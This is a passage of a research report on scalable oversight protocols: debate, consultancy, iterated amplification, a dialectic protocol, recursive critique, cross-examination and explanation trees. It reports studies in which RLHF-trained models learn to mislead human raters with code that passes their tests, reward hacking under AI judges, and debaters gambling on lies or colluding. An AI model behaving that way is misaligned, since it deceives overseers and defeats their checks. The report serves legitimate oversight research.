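# Dialectic, debate and iterated amplification: protocols for AI-assisted human judgement

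## What problem are these protocols meant to solve?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a more capable system. Most proposals in the field start from the premise that AI systems will have to help with their own supervision. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the two best known, debate and iterated amplification, in 2018. In debate, two models defend their answers against each other before a judge. A dialectic protocol would instead have a single model argue for a thesis, then for its negation, and then propose a synthesis.

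People need such help because training a model requires a training signal: labels, rewards or anything else a learning algorithm can use to measure how well the model is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute the signal for a game of Go. People supply it for labelling images or driving well, either by demonstrating the task or by judging attempts at it. Neither source is good enough for designing a transit system or setting economic policy, because no single person can take in enough of the problem to say whether an answer is right, and the real results arrive years later.

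Human judgements of model outputs shape much of how today's AI assistants behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the original model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This works as long as judging a task is easier than doing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip, where people can recognise a good backflip even if they could never control the robot through one. RLHF runs into trouble when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to find.

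In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on algorithmic programming problems. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than those of the same model before training. The share of programs that were correct, which the researchers measured with the full set of about 34 tests per problem, barely rose. On problems that both versions got wrong, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

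Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. They had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students fell back on testing, which the model had learned to get past. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not grown lazy.

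Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an output is correct, how a human rates it, and the reward used in training. Training increases the reward, which approximates the human rating, and the rating tracks correctness only as far as the rater can check. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the model got better at the task and its remaining errors fooled people far less often. This indicates that the problem lay in the reward signal rather than in reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, and the students rating them would presumably have caught more bugs with more time. But every rater has some limit, and we can expect a more capable model to reach it even when the rater is an expert with plenty of time.

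### The rules of debate and consultancy

A protocol is a set of fixed rules for who speaks, who asks questions, who decides and what earns a reward. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides which answer is right at the end of an exchange. The overseer is the person, possibly helped by models, whose judgements or answers train a model. One person can fill both roles, as when a judge's verdicts become rewards, but some schemes have an overseer and no judge because they involve no contest.

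Debate, as Irving and colleagues define it in its simplest form, runs as follows:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which model wins. The instruction might be that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.
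5. The game is zero-sum: one model's win is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two models, Alice and Bob, answering the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two opponents chose to dispute, not a full list of each place's merits. A debater that abandons its answer midway ("Wait, no…Hawaii!") should lose. The researchers concede that this is unnatural for a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go,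 but they are concerned with how the models behave once training has taught them to open with their best answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, as a baseline for seeing what the second debater adds. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. A single expert, the consultant, must argue for whichever answer a coin flip assigns. The judge asks questions or voices doubts, and the consultant replies, until the judge chooses to stop and give a verdict. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, which keeps the amount of argument per round equal in the two protocols.

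The coin flip decides which answer the consultant must defend. Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater hears from one persuasive source that may be wrong and has no independent way to check it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that it can make consultancy artificially weak, because it forces the model to defend answers it would not have given. In open consultancy, the alternative, the consultant picks its own answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), the consultant's own choice was correct 84% of the time on questions without a source text. On those questions, a judge who always believed the consultant would score 84% under open consultancy and 50% under the coin flip. Accuracy figures for consultancy are therefore hard to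 interpret without knowing which version was used.

### Amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification, the other main approach, makes an overseer more capable by letting them consult copies of a model on subquestions, with no contest between models. A distillation step then trains a faster model to reproduce what the amplified overseer would answer.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city planner choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Her unaided judgement may be far from the best possible, and data on how such systems turn out take ten years to arrive. In the amplification step, she asks a model three easier questions: which design is more useful, what each costs in total, and what could go wrong with each. Separate copies of the model answer the questions, and the planner uses their answers to make the decision herself. Her decision depends on facts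 and on value judgements, such as how much extra risk a lower price can justify. If things go well, she reaches a better decision with these helpers than she or one copy of the model would have reached alone.

The planner's question and final answer then become one of many training examples. In the distillation step, a new model learns from these examples to produce answers of the same kind directly, without going through the subquestions. With the new model as the planner's assistant, the two steps can be repeated on harder questions. This process is called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

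### Advice and training signals

A protocol can help a person make a decision now, or it can produce rewards for training a model. Researchers often discuss the two uses together, and the same transcript could serve either, but evidence about one use only partly applies to the other.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe the advice case, in which a fixed model has already produced an answer and a user with limited time has to accept or reject it. They note that this has the structure of consultancy, since the user typically questions one model, with no second model arguing the other side. Debate can also give advice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. In the basic debate version, participants chose between two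 claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers measured whether people ended up with the right answer. They see debate as a future source of training signals, but they did not train any model on the verdicts in this study.

The same methods can also be used in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to write critiques arguing that its solutions were wrong. A weaker model, which stayed unchanged, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct. If six votes went in favour, the solver's turn earned 0.75 and the critic's turn 0.25, and training adjusted the model to earn more in both roles. In a comparison run without the critic,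 the rewards given by the judge rose while the share of correct answers fell, much as the students' approval had drifted away from correctness in the programming study. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for far longer. In early runs with no word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limiting each critique to at most 150 words fixed this, but left some critiques too short to make their point properly.

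A person who reads one debate faces nothing like the runaway critic. The debaters may happen to touch on some weaknesses in that person's judgement, whereas training runs through a great many exchanges and reinforces any trick that works. Errors also have different consequences. Elasky and colleagues point out that wrongly approving an answer is the worse mistake in a training signal, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward. But for a patient weighing a diagnosis, rejecting a correct answer can do as much harm as accepting a false one.

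The two uses also differ in whether the user needs to see the argument. Someone who wants advice does, but a user of a model trained through debate may need only its answer. Irving and colleagues remark that after training, it suffices to stop at the second step of their game, when the model has given its answer but no debate has begun. If the method works, the debates during training have already made false answers a losing strategy.

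Most experiments so far fall between the two. Researchers prompt existing models to act as debaters or consultants and record how often the judge is right. In their 2024 comparison, Kenton and colleagues call this a proxy for a protocol's value in training, and note that the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters that have finished learning from the judge's signal.

### What the judge lacks

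To test oversight at all, an experimenter needs a judge who is at a disadvantage. There are two ways to create one.

Under information asymmetry, the judge lacks a text that the models can see. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, which the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the interface marked genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them even while distrusting everything else the debaters wrote. Quotations could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. The first debate experiment gave the judge even less information. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels chosen by the debaters. According to the announcement that accompanied the original proposal, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), language models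 were then too weak for a proper test, so the experimenters used a gap in knowledge between judge and debaters as a substitute for a gap in capability.

Under capability asymmetry, the judge sees everything the models see and still cannot solve the problem. The programming students were in this position, with the whole program on the screen. The judge is also in this position in one of the pairings Elasky and colleagues tested on abstract grid puzzles, where the debating model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) states the condition formally. It assigns capabilities κ₁ and κ₂ to two models and κ_J to the judge, and assumes that accuracy without help rises with capability. The weak condition, κ_J < max(κ₁, κ₂), means that the judge is less capable than at least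 one model. The strong condition, κ_J < min(κ₁, κ₂), means that the judge is less capable than both.

The difference matters because an honest debater can win easily when the text is hidden, by quoting a decisive sentence that the judge will understand at once. A judge who can already see the whole problem gains nothing from a quotation. That judge needs help seeing what follows from the problem, and may not be able to follow an argument that explains it. Success with hidden texts could therefore reflect a good search for evidence more than any improvement in judging, and Elasky and colleagues interpret part of the earlier evidence that way. Kenton and colleagues raised a related objection in 2024, that future systems will presumably surpass people in mathematics, reasoning and creativity, and that withholding an article from the judge simulates none of these advantages.

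Real cases do not always fit one category. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no private text, but the debaters could draw on facts about topics such as mirror life that most participants had probably never encountered, and no interface verified those facts. A capability gap can also change during an experiment. In the mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model under training started slightly below that level and peaked at about 75%, so the gap appeared only during training.

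## What is the dialectic protocol, step by step?

In debate and in consultancy, a model starts from an answer and defends it to the end. In May 2018 Gordon Worley, a blogger on AI alignment, sketched a protocol in which the answer can change as the arguments accumulate. He was responding to the debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, which had just appeared. He told his readers at the outset that he doubted debate would work and preferred the idea of "safety via dialectic". A single model does all the arguing:

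1. The model receives a question and proposes an answer, the thesis.
2. It makes statements in support of the thesis, up to a limit on their number or on the time spent.
3. It negates the thesis, which gives the antithesis.
4. It makes statements in support of the antithesis, under the same kind of limit.
5. It proposes a synthesis of the two. Taken together, all the statements must make the synthesis more likely to be true than the thesis, and more likely than the antithesis.
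6. The synthesis becomes the new thesis, and the model repeats steps 2 to 5 until it reaches a limit on the whole search.

Step 5 defines progress as a synthesis that is more probable than both the thesis and its negation, given all the statements made. In symbols, P(S | E) > P(T | E) and P(S | E) > P(not T | E), where S is the synthesis, T is the thesis and E is all the statements made. Worley gave the condition only in words, but the symbols make it easier to check what it allows.

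During training, an outside judge, probably a person, may assess the statements and how strongly they support each of the three positions. Worley intended the model to eventually make these assessments itself. He did not explain how anyone would know the model was ready, which is a serious gap if the protocol is meant for questions where people cannot check the answer. Even before then, the judge's ratings would presumably have the same weakness as ratings in RLHF.

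Worley said his fuller proposal, "dialectical alignment", was not yet ready for publication and that he hoped to say more soon. No fuller version seems to have appeared. *Map and Territory Cross-Posts* (Worley, 2019) collects 33 posts from his blog, and the only one that mentions dialectic in its title is an older essay about human conversation. A later post, *Comparing AI Alignment Approaches to Minimize False Positive Risk*, compares three broad approaches to alignment. In it, Worley groups debate with IDA and lists his own work under value learning, in which an AI learns what people want. He does not mention dialectic.

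The older essay, *Debate and Dialectic*, explains Worley's aim. In a debate, two speakers address a listener. The listener wins by ending up with true beliefs, but each speaker wins only if the listener adopts that speaker's beliefs, so a speaker who is wrong still does best by being persuasive. In a dialectic, everyone shares the same payoff, getting closer to the truth. Worley admits that this is unstable among people, because anyone whose view prevails gains prestige, and once one speaker starts competing, the others follow. Having a single model argue both sides removes the rival speaker but not every bad incentive, since the model can argue weakly against an answer it stands to gain from keeping.

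### Where the formula comes from

Worley's protocol follows the sequence of thesis, antithesis and synthesis, and can repeat it over several rounds, as the philosopher Hegel's process can. The sequence alone can suggest a single pass. *Thought Flow Nets* (2021), a paper that draws on Hegel to let models revise their own predictions, credits Heinrich Moritz Chalybäus with popularising the sequence, which is commonly attributed to Hegel. The paper also cites a 1958 work by Mueller against equating it with Hegel's method.

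Socratic questioning, as in Plato's dialogues, needs two people. One states a view, and the other asks questions that may expose a contradiction in it. The questioner does not have to defend the opposite view or propose a synthesis. According to *Thought Flow Nets*, the opposing sides are people in Plato and views or definitions in Hegel. A single reasoner can therefore supply both of Hegel's sides, as the model does in Worley's sketch.

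### Worley's case against debate

Worley made his main objection with the holiday example, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Bob's answer makes Alice realise she should have said Hawaii, she cannot switch without losing. Bob therefore wins and the traveller goes to Bali, although Alice now knows of a better place. Worley counts this as a loss for both debaters.

He traced the problem to two features of debate. The models must commit to their answers before hearing any arguments, and the zero-sum reward gives neither a reason to move to a third answer. He therefore thought debate could pick a winner and discourage lying but could not improve the answers. To do that, it would have to be part of a larger process that lets the models change, such as IDA. He also doubted that judges could reliably catch and punish lies, and worried that adversarial training would produce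 models optimised for winning debates rather than for what people value.

Irving and colleagues can reply that training should already have taught Alice to open with Hawaii. They note that if the judge can rank any two destinations, a debate of two statements is enough to find the best one. Alice can win only by opening with the best destination, because Bob can beat any other by naming a better one.

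This reply depends on the debaters playing close to optimally, and Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play optimally. It also offers little help to someone who needs advice today from models not trained through debate. If a model first comes up with Hawaii during the debate, the rules give that person no way to benefit from it. So Worley's objection is weak against debate as a training method but considerably stronger against debate as a source of advice.

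### Two refinements that Worley welcomed

Worley singled out two variations from later in the debate paper. One lets each debater see its opponent's activations, the numerical states a neural network computes while producing its output, from earlier turns. This effectively turns the two models into one model competing against itself. During training, these activations are treated as fixed inputs, so Alice cannot learn to shape hers to disrupt Bob's play. Irving and colleagues expect sharing activations to make good play easier to learn. An intentional lie would become trivial to discover, though it might still be hard to refute in front of the judge.

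Worley liked this because it allows the information sharing he wanted from dialectic. But it changes only what the debaters know. They still commit to their answers at the start, and one still gains what the other loses. If Alice privately comes to prefer Hawaii, Bob can now see that, and his best move is to use it to argue against Alaska.

The other variation replaces the simple verdict with graded scores. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and give Bob the negative of that score. When the judge can only declare a winner, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble. Suppose Alice is heading for a narrow defeat, with a score of −0.2. She could tell a lie that has a 20% chance of getting past Bob and earning her 0.2, and an 80% chance of being exposed and earning her −0.8. Under a simple verdict, the lie would raise her chance of winning from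 zero to 20%, but under graded scores it would lower her expected score from −0.2 to −0.6, so she does better by staying honest.

Graded scores remove the reward for gambles that make the average result worse. They don't deter a lie that is likely to succeed, and they require more work from the judge. They may also discourage some useful risks, because a losing debater sometimes searches for a subtle argument that turns out to matter. In the Hawaii example, the judge could let Alice lose by less if she offers a better destination late in the debate. But the two scores would still add up to zero, so any credit she received would lower Bob's score, and he would still have an incentive to talk the judge out of Hawaii.

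A third variation, which Worley did not single out, comes closer to answering his complaint. Irving and colleagues suggest treating each turn as if a new pair of debaters had made it, and having the judge decide which of the two made the better statement. The Alice in turn seven then has no motive to defend a mistake made by the Alice in turn two. She could presumably abandon Alaska too, if the judge found that useful. But the judge has to evaluate single statements in the middle of an argument, which is hard in the same way that an amateur can see who won a game of Go but often can't tell which moves were mistakes, even afterwards.

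The more obvious fix would be to reward both debaters when they reach a better answer together. Irving and colleagues considered a related idea, rewarding both for honesty, but rejected it because the judge has no independent definition of honesty to apply, so the two models could collude on consistent but false statements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* nevertheless returns to cooperation, replacing fixed opposing positions with a joint search for the truth.

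### How does a model negate an answer?

Negation is simple for a yes-or-no question. If the thesis is that a program is correct, the antithesis is that it contains an error. But the negation of "Bali is the best destination" is "Bali is not the best destination", which doesn't tell the traveller where to go. The model could name a rival such as Alaska instead, but then both claims may be wrong, and someone has to decide which rival to consider. Worley did not specify which kind of negation he meant.

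*Self-reflecting Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar loop for a single model, with a more flexible definition of opposition. The opposition has to contradict only one thing that the proposition implies. Formally, the proposition must imply some statement w, and the opposition must imply not-w. Going to Bali implies that the traveller's passport will arrive in time, so "the passport will be late" counts as an opposition. So does "Alaska is the best destination", because it implies that Bali is not. This definition gives the model something definite to argue for but doesn't specify which implication to attack, so a model could protect its thesis by picking a trivial one.

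Whichever definition the designer chooses, the model will sometimes have to argue for something false. If it argues for a thesis and its strict negation, this happens in every cycle, because the two cannot both be true. Debate does not require this. Irving and colleagues stress that their debaters choose what to argue for and may even agree, so no debater is assigned to fool the judge. Whether the dialectic protocol would teach a model to mislead depends on what the designer rewards. Rewarding the model for making each side as convincing as possible would be riskier than rewarding it for a sound synthesis, and Worley did not choose between them.

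### Why a vague synthesis wins

Worley wanted the synthesis to be "better supported" than the two positions before it, by which he meant more likely to be true given the statements. This condition has a flaw that he did not discuss. To illustrate it with an example made up for this report, suppose that exactly one of three destinations is best for the traveller, and that after both rounds of argument the chances are 0.40 for Bali, 0.35 for Alaska and 0.25 for Hawaii.

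The thesis, "Bali", has a probability of 0.40, and its negation has 0.60. The model proposes "Bali or Hawaii" as its synthesis, which passes the test because its probability, 0.65, is higher than both. Yet the traveller knows less than before about where to go. If she tosses a coin between the two places, her chance of reaching the best destination is 0.325, lower than the 0.40 she would have had by going to Bali.

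The problem is general. Adding alternatives to an answer can never make it less likely to be true, so a rule based only on probability will always favour the vaguer of two answers when one includes the other. The scoring rule must therefore penalise vagueness. The table compares two ways of doing so. One divides the credit for a correct answer equally among the destinations named, and the other subtracts 0.10 for every destination after the first.

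| Answer | Probability of being true | Credit divided among destinations | Probability minus 0.10 per extra destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Not Bali (Alaska or Hawaii) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Bali or Hawaii | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| Bali or Alaska | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| Any of the three | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.80 |

A penalty of 0.10 is too small, because the least informative answer still scores highest. "Bali" wins only if the penalty exceeds 0.35. Dividing the credit works here, but it never scores a shortlist above the single most likely destination, even when all three are almost equally likely. A traveller who can wait a week and find out more may well prefer a shortlist. The right penalty depends on what the person will do with the answer, so no single formula will suit every question.

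Probability alone also rules out the move Worley wanted. Suppose the statements include some facts that Irving and colleagues mention in passing: it is February, and Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. The chances might then be 0.10 for Bali, 0.30 for Alaska and 0.60 for Hawaii. Hawaii is clearly the best answer, but it fails the test because "not Bali" has a probability of 0.90. Any destination other than Bali implies "not Bali", so it can never be more likely. When the antithesis is the strict negation of the thesis, a synthesis can pass only if it leaves open whether the thesis was true. If the antithesis were Alaska instead, Hawaii would pass, at 0.60 against 0.30 and 0.10. But "Alaska or Hawaii" would score higher still, so the penalty for lost content is still necessary.

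Debate faces a similar problem when a debater claims that a question is too hard to answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward justified admissions of ignorance, but note that debate becomes useless if such an admission can win on any question. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob can defeat this by showing an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska calls into question. Instructing the judge to reward the most useful true statement also helps, since "Bali" is more useful than "Bali or Hawaii". Researchers could notice that debaters plead ignorance too often, but they may not be able to tell whether a particular plea deserved to succeed. The dialectic protocol has no opposing debater to challenge a vague synthesis, so preventing vagueness depends entirely on the scoring rule and whoever applies it.

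### When does the cycle stop?

Worley limited the statements in each round and the search as a whole, but gave no values for these limits and no other stopping criterion. A limit ensures that the process ends, but not that the last synthesis is better than the first. He acknowledged that the cycle may never converge on a synthesis that becomes more likely as it takes in more evidence, and he had no general solution to this problem.

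He added, fairly, that the debate paper offered none either, but Irving and colleagues do propose a way to detect the failure. By the end of a debate, further statements should no longer change the judge's mind. Experimenters can ask for the judge's opinion at several points, and if it is still switching sides at the end, the method is not working.

The same check could mislead researchers if they applied it to the dialectic protocol without fixing the scoring rule. With the original chances, the model moves from "Bali" at 0.40 to "Bali or Hawaii" at 0.65. In the next cycle it can propose "Bali, Hawaii or Alaska" at 1.00, and no later synthesis can score higher. Recorded support would rise steadily and then level off, as researchers would hope, even though the traveller had learned nothing.

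*Self-reflecting Large Language Models* can make its loop settle in a different sense, by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, each time the model writes a unified response. The temperature for the opposition stays constant. Successive responses should then vary less, whether or not the arguments have improved.

A more informative measure would be the probability of the best specific answer, such as the leading destination. In the example, it rises from 0.40 for Bali to 0.60 for Hawaii once the new facts are added. It can also fall for good reason. If a model starts out 90% sure of Bali and then learns about the passport, its confidence in any one destination should probably drop, and a protocol that penalised the drop would train the model to ignore evidence against its leading answer. If the model weighs evidence correctly, the measure should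 hold steady or rise on average, so researchers would have to look for convergence across many questions.

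## Which other protocols rely on questions and critique?

In the dialectic protocol, one model argues, objects and revises without needing anyone to question it. Other protocols vary in how many models take part, whether one model's gain is another's loss, whether the answer can change during the exchange, and who asks the questions.

The table compares debate, consultancy, the dialectic protocol and five other protocols on these four properties. In disagreement resolution, two models that disagree look together for the point they disagree on and may change their answers. In recursive self-critique, critics judge the work of earlier critics. In cross-examination, one model questions another until the answers contradict each other. In an explanation tree, a model explains its own explanations. In market making, one model predicts what the judge will end up believing, and a second model looks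 for arguments that would change that prediction.

| Protocol | Models | Opposed rewards? | Can the answer change? | Who asks questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two | Yes, zero-sum | No | Nobody, in the basic version |
| Consultancy | One | No opponent | No | The judge |
| Dialectic protocol | One | No opponent | Yes, at each synthesis | Nobody |
| Disagreement resolution | Two | No | Yes | The two models |
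| Recursive self-critique | One, run several times | No | Yes, at each level | Nobody |
| Cross-examination | Two, or one in two roles | No rewards, only prompts | No, the examiner accepts or rejects it | The examiner |
| Explanation tree | One, plus a logic solver | No rewards, only prompts | The solver picks it at the end | A fixed program |
| Market making | Two | Largely | Yes, at each prediction | Nobody, in the basic version |

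Market making uses an adversary but allows the answer to change, so a designer can accept Worley's complaint about early commitment and still use opposing rewards.

### Two meanings of "recursive"

Researchers use "recursive" to describe both critiques of critiques and decomposition, which iterated amplification uses. In a critique of a critique, the question stays the same at every level. For example, an adviser tells the city planner to choose the first transit design, a critic replies that the adviser's cost estimate omits the tunnels, and a second critic checks whether the estimate omits them. Decomposition replaces the question with different, smaller ones at each level, such as what each design costs.

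If the planner breaks her question into subquestions, she needs a usable answer to each one that her decision depends on. With a chain of critiques, she may be able to decide by resolving only the point in dispute, provided the critics have picked the right one.

### Is it easier to criticise a critique?

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) start from the common assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. (They are not the team that ran the programming study.) Since a critique also has to be produced, they suggest that checking a critique should be easier than writing one, and that the same should hold for critiques of critiques and each level beyond. For example, a reader who can't find the error in a long proof may still be able to judge a critic's claim that line 12 is wrong.

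In their protocol, a critic reads the question and two independent answers, explains what is right or wrong with them, and gives their own answer. A second-order critic reads the same material plus two critiques, and also gives an answer. A third-order critic reads all of that plus two second-order critiques. Critics at every level may reject everything they have read.

The researchers first tested this on people judging other people's work. They gave 32 recruited graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level. Accuracy rose with each level on all five sets.

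But a second-order critique draws on more work than a single answer does: two answers, two critiques and the final critique, or five pieces in all. The fair comparison is with a majority vote that also uses five pieces, either five independent answers or two answers and three critiques, with the critiques voting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method.

| Questions | One answer | One critique | One second-order critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
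|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Most of the improvement disappears once effort is equal. With 64 questions, one question is about 1.6 percentage points. The second-order critique beats the vote of three critiques by less than one question on three of the five sets, and by fewer than three questions even in mathematics. The third level reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes using seven pieces of work, so the advantage was again only two or three questions.

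These results fit the hypothesis, but a small amount of luck would also produce them. There is better evidence that critics do more than follow the majority. Second-order critics in mathematics were right 90.6% of the time, while going with the majority of the judgements they saw would have been right 81.3% of the time.

The second experiment is closer to the oversight problem. The same people judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on harder mathematics questions and on an English test for language students. Both models were better than the people at these questions. The researchers removed questions that a model always or never got right. The model wrote the answers and every critique except the last in the chain, which a person wrote. Each cell shows the person's accuracy first and the model's second.

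| Task and model | Answer | Critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 / 46.1 | 53.1 / 47.7 | 56.3 / 50.8 | 54.7 / – |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 / 63.3 | 68.8 / 61.7 | 70.3 / 64.1 | 65.6 / – |
| English, 7B | 34.4 / 52.3 | 59.4 / 61.7 | 67.2 / 64.8 | 64.1 / – |
| English, 72B | 34.4 / 65.6 | 67.2 / 65.6 | 64.1 / 68.0 | 71.9 / – |

In all four pairings, people who read two of the model's answers were more accurate than the answers were. This is encouraging, since a person who could answer only 34% of the English questions alone reached 59% or 67% by comparing the model's work. The evidence for the recursive part of the hypothesis is weaker. Accuracy rose from the first to the second level of critique in three pairings, and fell from the second to the third in three. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per task, so some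 of these changes may be noise. The experiment also included no equal-effort votes, and a vote among several of the model's answers might have done as well as the human critic.

In the third experiment, models filled every role. The tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading, and results were averaged over ten runs. Critiques at any level mostly failed to improve on the accuracy of the model's first answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On the mathematics questions in this group, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% for answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the three levels of critique. Some of this rise may come from how the questions were selected, because a model that was unlucky in its first answers will tend to do better when it tries again.

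The same model's critics rarely departed from the answers they read. When both answers were right, the critic was right 98.4% of the time, and when both were wrong, it was right 1.1% of the time. When one was right and one wrong, the critic chose correctly in 55.5% of cases, barely better than chance. These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may be better critics. But a chain of critiques adds little if each critic only repeats what the previous level agreed on.

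None of the three experiments included a participant who was trying to mislead. A model trained to write critiques that people accept could learn to write bad critiques that still persuade them, just as the programming model learned to write bugs that got past the students' tests.

### Cross-examination and its blind spot

Cross-examination assumes, as in a courtroom, that a false statement will probably conflict with something else the witness says, so it needs no second opinion about the subject. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) tried this on language models in *LM vs LM*. An examiner model receives a claim made by another model, the examinee, and asks a first set of questions about it. It then asks follow-up questions until it has no more or reaches a limit of five turns, and declares the claim correct or incorrect.

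In one exchange, the examinee had claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus and described Hera as the goddess of marriage. The examiner rejected the claim without needing to consult a reference work. In most of the experiments, the examiner and examinee were the same model with different prompts.

The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. With GPT-3 in both roles and a majority verdict from three examinations, the examiner caught 71% to 78% of the false claims, and 79% to 83% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18% to 23% of the false claims. Without follow-up questions, the share caught by cross-examination fell by about six or seven percentage points. The comparison favours cross-examination somewhat, because three examinations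 of six or seven questions each use far more computation than one "Are you sure?"

The method fails when the examinee's errors are consistent with each other. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When asked for the number of vertices, it answered eight again and added that three edges meet at each. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given it wrong information.

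This is a serious limit for oversight. The examinees in the study had no incentive to pass the questioning. If developers rewarded a model for passing cross-examination, it would presumably learn to keep its answers consistent, and a more capable model would be better at that.

Later work has kept the idea but changed what the answers have to agree with. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that breaks a model's explanation into simple facts and uses them to write yes-or-no questions. The system works out in advance which answers would be consistent with the explanation, then looks for mismatches. It can therefore flag an explanation that conflicts with the model's other answers, even if the original answer was right. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) instead checks for agreement across different models. That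 may help with the octahedron problem, since two models are less likely to share an error, but it won't help when both learned the error from similar training data.

### Explanation trees

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, named their method after Socratic questioning. Their explanation trees come closer to the dialectic protocol than cross-examination does, because the model has to explain why a statement is true and also why it is false. But the model does not decide which explanation is better. An ordinary algorithm does that, in four stages:

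1. The model receives a statement, such as "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", and writes several explanations for "true" and several for "false".
2. A program checks each explanation by asking the model whether it is true and whether its negation is true. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the explanation counts as reliable and that branch stops.
3. If the model contradicts itself, the explanation becomes a new statement, and the model has to explain why it would be true and why it would be false. The program discards branches that never reach a reliable explanation.
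4. A solver assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in the tree so as to satisfy the greatest total weight of constraints. Some constraints represent how firmly the model believes an explanation, and others represent which statements support or contradict each other.

As an example of the last stage, suppose the tree has one explanation on each side. "Kirk is a character in Star Trek" has a belief weight of 0.9 and counts against the original statement. "Kirk commands a ship in Star Wars" has a weight of 0.3 and counts in favour. The logical link between each explanation and the statement has a weight of 1. If the solver labels the statement false, it can keep both links and the first explanation, for a total of 2.9. If it labels the statement true, it has to give up the first explanation and reaches only 2.3, so it chooses "false".

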